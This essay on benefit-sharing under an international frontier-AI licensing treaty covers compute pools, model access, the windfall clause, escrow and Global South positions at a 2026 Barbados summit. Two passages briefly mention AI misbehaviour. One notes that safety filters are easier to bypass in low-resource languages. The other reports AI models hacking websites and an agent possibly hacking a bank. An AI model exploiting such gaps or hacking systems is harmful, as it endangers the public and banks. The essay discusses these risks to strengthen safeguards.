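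Suppose a treaty fund spent $30 million on 1,000 H100 chips, at $30,000 each, for a group of low-income states. The chips would go to whichever member had reliable electricity and fast internet, and universities, ministries and start-ups in the other countries would apply for time on them. Those users would need data in local languages and engineers who could adapt a model. The engineers may be harder to keep than the chips, because companies abroad hire them away. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

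Even a pool this small could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just under four months. The resulting model would be far behind today's frontier, but better algorithms will get more out of the same computation, so the authority should inspect shared pools like any other data center. Cloud computing is safer to share than chips because the provider can cut off a customer, but that also makes it less dependable for the recipient. Data in neglected languages carries little risk, while training methods carry the most because a state that already had chips could use those methods to build what the treaty forbids.

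### Access to finished models

People can use a foreign model through an app, through local software that sends requests to the developer's data center, or by running a copy of published weights. Companies already sell the first two kinds of access almost everywhere. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine in January 2025. A promise of access is therefore useful only if it makes models cheaper, more dependable or better suited to their users.

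Many people could not use a model at any price, because about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study found that 47% of city residents had access but only 12% of rural residents did. In a village, a model would mostly help through someone with internet access, such as a nurse, whose clinic would still need staff and money. *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, which introduces an interview about the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, sees AI's main promise in this kind of indirect help, because poor countries have too few doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials.

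If the developer keeps the weights, it can refuse dangerous requests, but its filters may not work equally well everywhere. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the subject in November 2026, and a summary by the UN's innovation network, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could give dangerous help to anyone able to translate a question. The authority should require tests in every language a license holder serves. Native speakers would have to help write these tests, which would give low-income states a paid role in the safety system.

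### Money and the windfall clause

A low-income state could receive money as payments to its government, cash transfers to its citizens, shares in AI companies, or grants from a global fund. It would need honest accounts and a way to pay people, but no data centers. Of the possible benefits, money also spreads dangerous capabilities the least, as long as exporters still control who can buy chips.

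The best-known design is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they exceed a set fraction of the world's economic output. For example, if world output were $120 trillion a year, the company might owe nothing on profits up to $120 billion (0.1% of output), 1% of profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion (1% of output), and 20% of anything above that.

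| Yearly profit | Yearly payment | Per person in developing countries (6.8 billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $1.29 |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | $25 |

Companies might sign such a clause because it costs them nothing unless they become enormously rich. For the same reason, a state that gave up frontier training today might receive nothing for many years. It would also be hard to enforce an old promise against a company earning $2 trillion. Making the clause a license condition would help, because the authority could refuse to renew the license of a company that didn't pay.

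A share of revenue would start paying immediately. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If the companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, 1% of it is $1.35 billion, or about 20 cents for each person in developing countries.

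| Purpose | Cost | Share of $135 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents for each of 6.8 billion people | $1.35 billion a year | 1% |
| $10 for each of them | $68 billion a year | 50% |
| $110 for each of 700 million people in extreme poverty | $77 billion a year | 57% |
| $100 for each of 6.8 billion people | $680 billion a year | 504% |

The payment of $110 would raise the annual income of someone living on $3 a day by a tenth. No plausible levy on today's revenue could fund that, let alone $100 for every person in the developing world. A 10% levy would fund the $100 payments only if revenue grew fiftyfold.

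The same $1.35 billion, divided among 67 states instead of billions of people, would give each state $20 million a year, perhaps enough for a competent AI regulator. A treaty that took effect soon should therefore fund regulators, language data and internet connections. It should set its funding as a percentage of revenue, which could later pay for cash transfers, because a fixed sum would become trivial if the industry kept growing.

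### Chips for Peace

In 2024, O'Keefe proposed a different design called "Chips for Peace." The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Dennis and colleagues compare this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

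A country that joined the coalition would pass a law on frontier AI and agree not to help high-risk models spread to non-members. In return, it might receive cheap computing power for its hospitals and universities. If it later let a smuggler move chips through its ports, the coalition could cut off that computing power.

This bargain suits Malaysia, which hosts data centers that Chinese developers use, better than Malawi, which has no frontier data centers. The poorest countries, which need help most, have the least to trade. An authority that wanted to help them would have to pay some states for enforcement and divide a separate fund according to need.

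Benefits could also make a race more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology brings a lagging state closer to the leader and leads it to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. This risk is small when the recipient has no developers and much greater when it has money, chips and ambition. A recipient of the second kind should get money or finished applications rather than training methods.

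### Promises that a supplier can break

A supplier can withdraw access in a day, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A country that has closed its AI program may then need years to rebuild it. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a frontier state broke its promise to share benefits, countries that had planned on them could end up more vulnerable than before.

The licensed states may become more tempted to break the promise over time. For example, if benefits cost them $3 billion a year and other countries' help with enforcement is worth $5 billion a year, they will keep paying. But if better AI lets them find smuggled chips on their own, and the value of outside help falls to $2 billion, they would gain $1 billion a year by stopping. A treaty can reduce this risk in four ways, none of which is enough alone.

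In an **escrow** arrangement, the supplier deposits money with a third party, which pays it out if access stops. If a middle-income country valued its access at $1 billion a year and would need five years to rebuild its own program, the deposit would have to be about $3.8 billion at the 10% discount rate used earlier. The money should be outside the suppliers' reach. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, which shows that a country can legally own money and still be unable to use it in a crisis. Escrow also replaces only the value of the access, and a hospital that has lost its diagnostic software can't immediately use cash in its place.

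**Equity.** Shares in the companies that hold licenses would grow in value with the industry, so a state would not have to guess today what AI will be worth in 2040. But a company's home government could tax the dividends heavily or seize the shares. Shares also would not by themselves guarantee use of the company's models. Iran owned a stake in the Eurodif enrichment plant but never received any uranium from it.

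The treaty could forbid a supplier to cut off a member except for a published safety reason, and require notice and a hearing unless the danger was immediate. A tribunal could rule quickly on whether the reason was genuine, but it could not itself restore service from a data center in Texas. Its ruling would matter most if it allowed states that had been wrongly cut off to suspend some of their enforcement duties.

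**Locally held weights.** A state that has a copy of a model can keep using it whatever the supplier does. The hardware need not be expensive. A trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, which would cost $390,000 at $30,000 each, although serving a whole country would take many more. But distributing more copies makes theft more likely. If each of 100 states had an independent 1% chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 63%. The authority should therefore distribute weights only when a leak would be tolerable.

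Countries without a developer can already download, for free, open-weight models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A licensing system with a strict test of weight security would stop developers from publishing the weights of new frontier models, so these countries would no longer get new models that nobody can take away from them.

To make up for that loss, examiners could reassess each licensed model a year after its release, and the authority could publish the weights of those that posed little danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen could still do so a year later, but many older models would pass, and recipients could run them indefinitely. Together with money paid in advance, these weights would protect a low-income state better than a promise of permanent access to the newest model.

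### Dependence, and the case for ordinary AI

Some critics object that benefits leave recipients dependent even if suppliers keep every promise. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. A country that relies on foreign models to run its schools and tax offices has less of this ability, even if the models are cheap.

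Conditions on the benefits can make matters worse. Dennis and colleagues mention rules against developing competing models, or requirements to use only the supplier's cloud. They note that technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, often came with patent restrictions that kept poorer countries from adapting the equipment. A licensing treaty would impose the first condition on every state without a license, however generous the benefits, because it would forbid those states to train a competing frontier model.

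In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN scientific panel warned that a few countries control most of the world's computing power, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's response makes this worse, because the UN wants AI to spread quickly in developing countries but relies on large foreign companies for much of the infrastructure and expertise, which deepens the dependence its panel warns about.

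The best reply is that most countries need useful AI more than frontier AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel said in its November brief that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. The panel called the wider productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. By contrast, UNIN reports documented benefits from task-specific applications in health and agriculture. The panel thinks data has the highest reuse value of any investment countries could make, though it currently attracts the least investment. A country could adapt an open model to its own languages at modest cost, using rented chips and carefully chosen local data.

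This reply is convincing about what a poor country should spend its money on. A health ministry that wants to detect tuberculosis doesn't need a model that can do original mathematics. The reply is less convincing about political power, because if frontier models came to run much of the world economy, a country with excellent crop advice would still have no influence over the systems that set the price of its exports. Votes on the cap and the safety standard would address this problem better than extra computing power would.

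The reply also depends on ordinary AI staying legal. As algorithms improve, the authority may have to lower its compute threshold, and a training run that needed no license when a state signed the treaty could later require one. The treaty should protect clearly harmless, specialized models whatever their size, and should increase the compensation whenever the authority lowers the threshold.

### Positions in the Global South and the Bridgetown summit

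Developing countries, which often act together in diplomacy as the Global South, have mostly asked for access, money and a say in making the rules. They differ on how much to restrict developers, and some hope to have frontier developers of their own.

India has asked for wider access without tighter control. In February 2026 it hosted a summit whose declaration, endorsed by 86 countries, stressed affordable access to AI resources and mentioned a voluntary charter for spreading them (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). India also signed a declaration with the United States that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). Its government is also buying chips for a national AI program. A treaty that offered India only access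 would probably disappoint it.

Brazil chaired the 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. In their statement on AI, the leaders called for the UN to be at the center of global AI governance and defended countries' digital sovereignty. African governments have been more specific about money. A declaration from an April 2025 summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, 44 times what a 1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise in a year.

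China takes part in this diplomacy as a developing country, but under a licensing treaty it would be one of the main suppliers of benefits. According to Dennis and colleagues, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a basic principle and promises poorer countries infrastructure and AI products. Chinese companies' open-weight models already provide some of this. China would therefore have to explain to its partners why a treaty that gave it licenses might stop its companies from publishing their next models.

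The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on November 23, 2026, brought many of these demands together. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that recent cases of AI models hacking into websites had prompted the summit. He told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The hosts did not plan to negotiate binding rules.

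UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South.

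States that depend on foreign models worry about losing access to them. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should also be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, and that this had "to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). She agreed, too, that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados is too small a market to impose these terms alone, but a licensing authority could write both into every license, along with a right to continued use.

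Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the Call to Action is a political appeal with no firm financial commitments, and found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised anything. In February, the head of the American delegation in India said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Guterres hopes to raise about $3 billion at first for a fund to build AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors. A licensing authority could supply the money from license fees. If each of six licenses brought in the $1 billion a year in extra profit assumed earlier, a fee of half that profit would raise the $3 billion in the first year.
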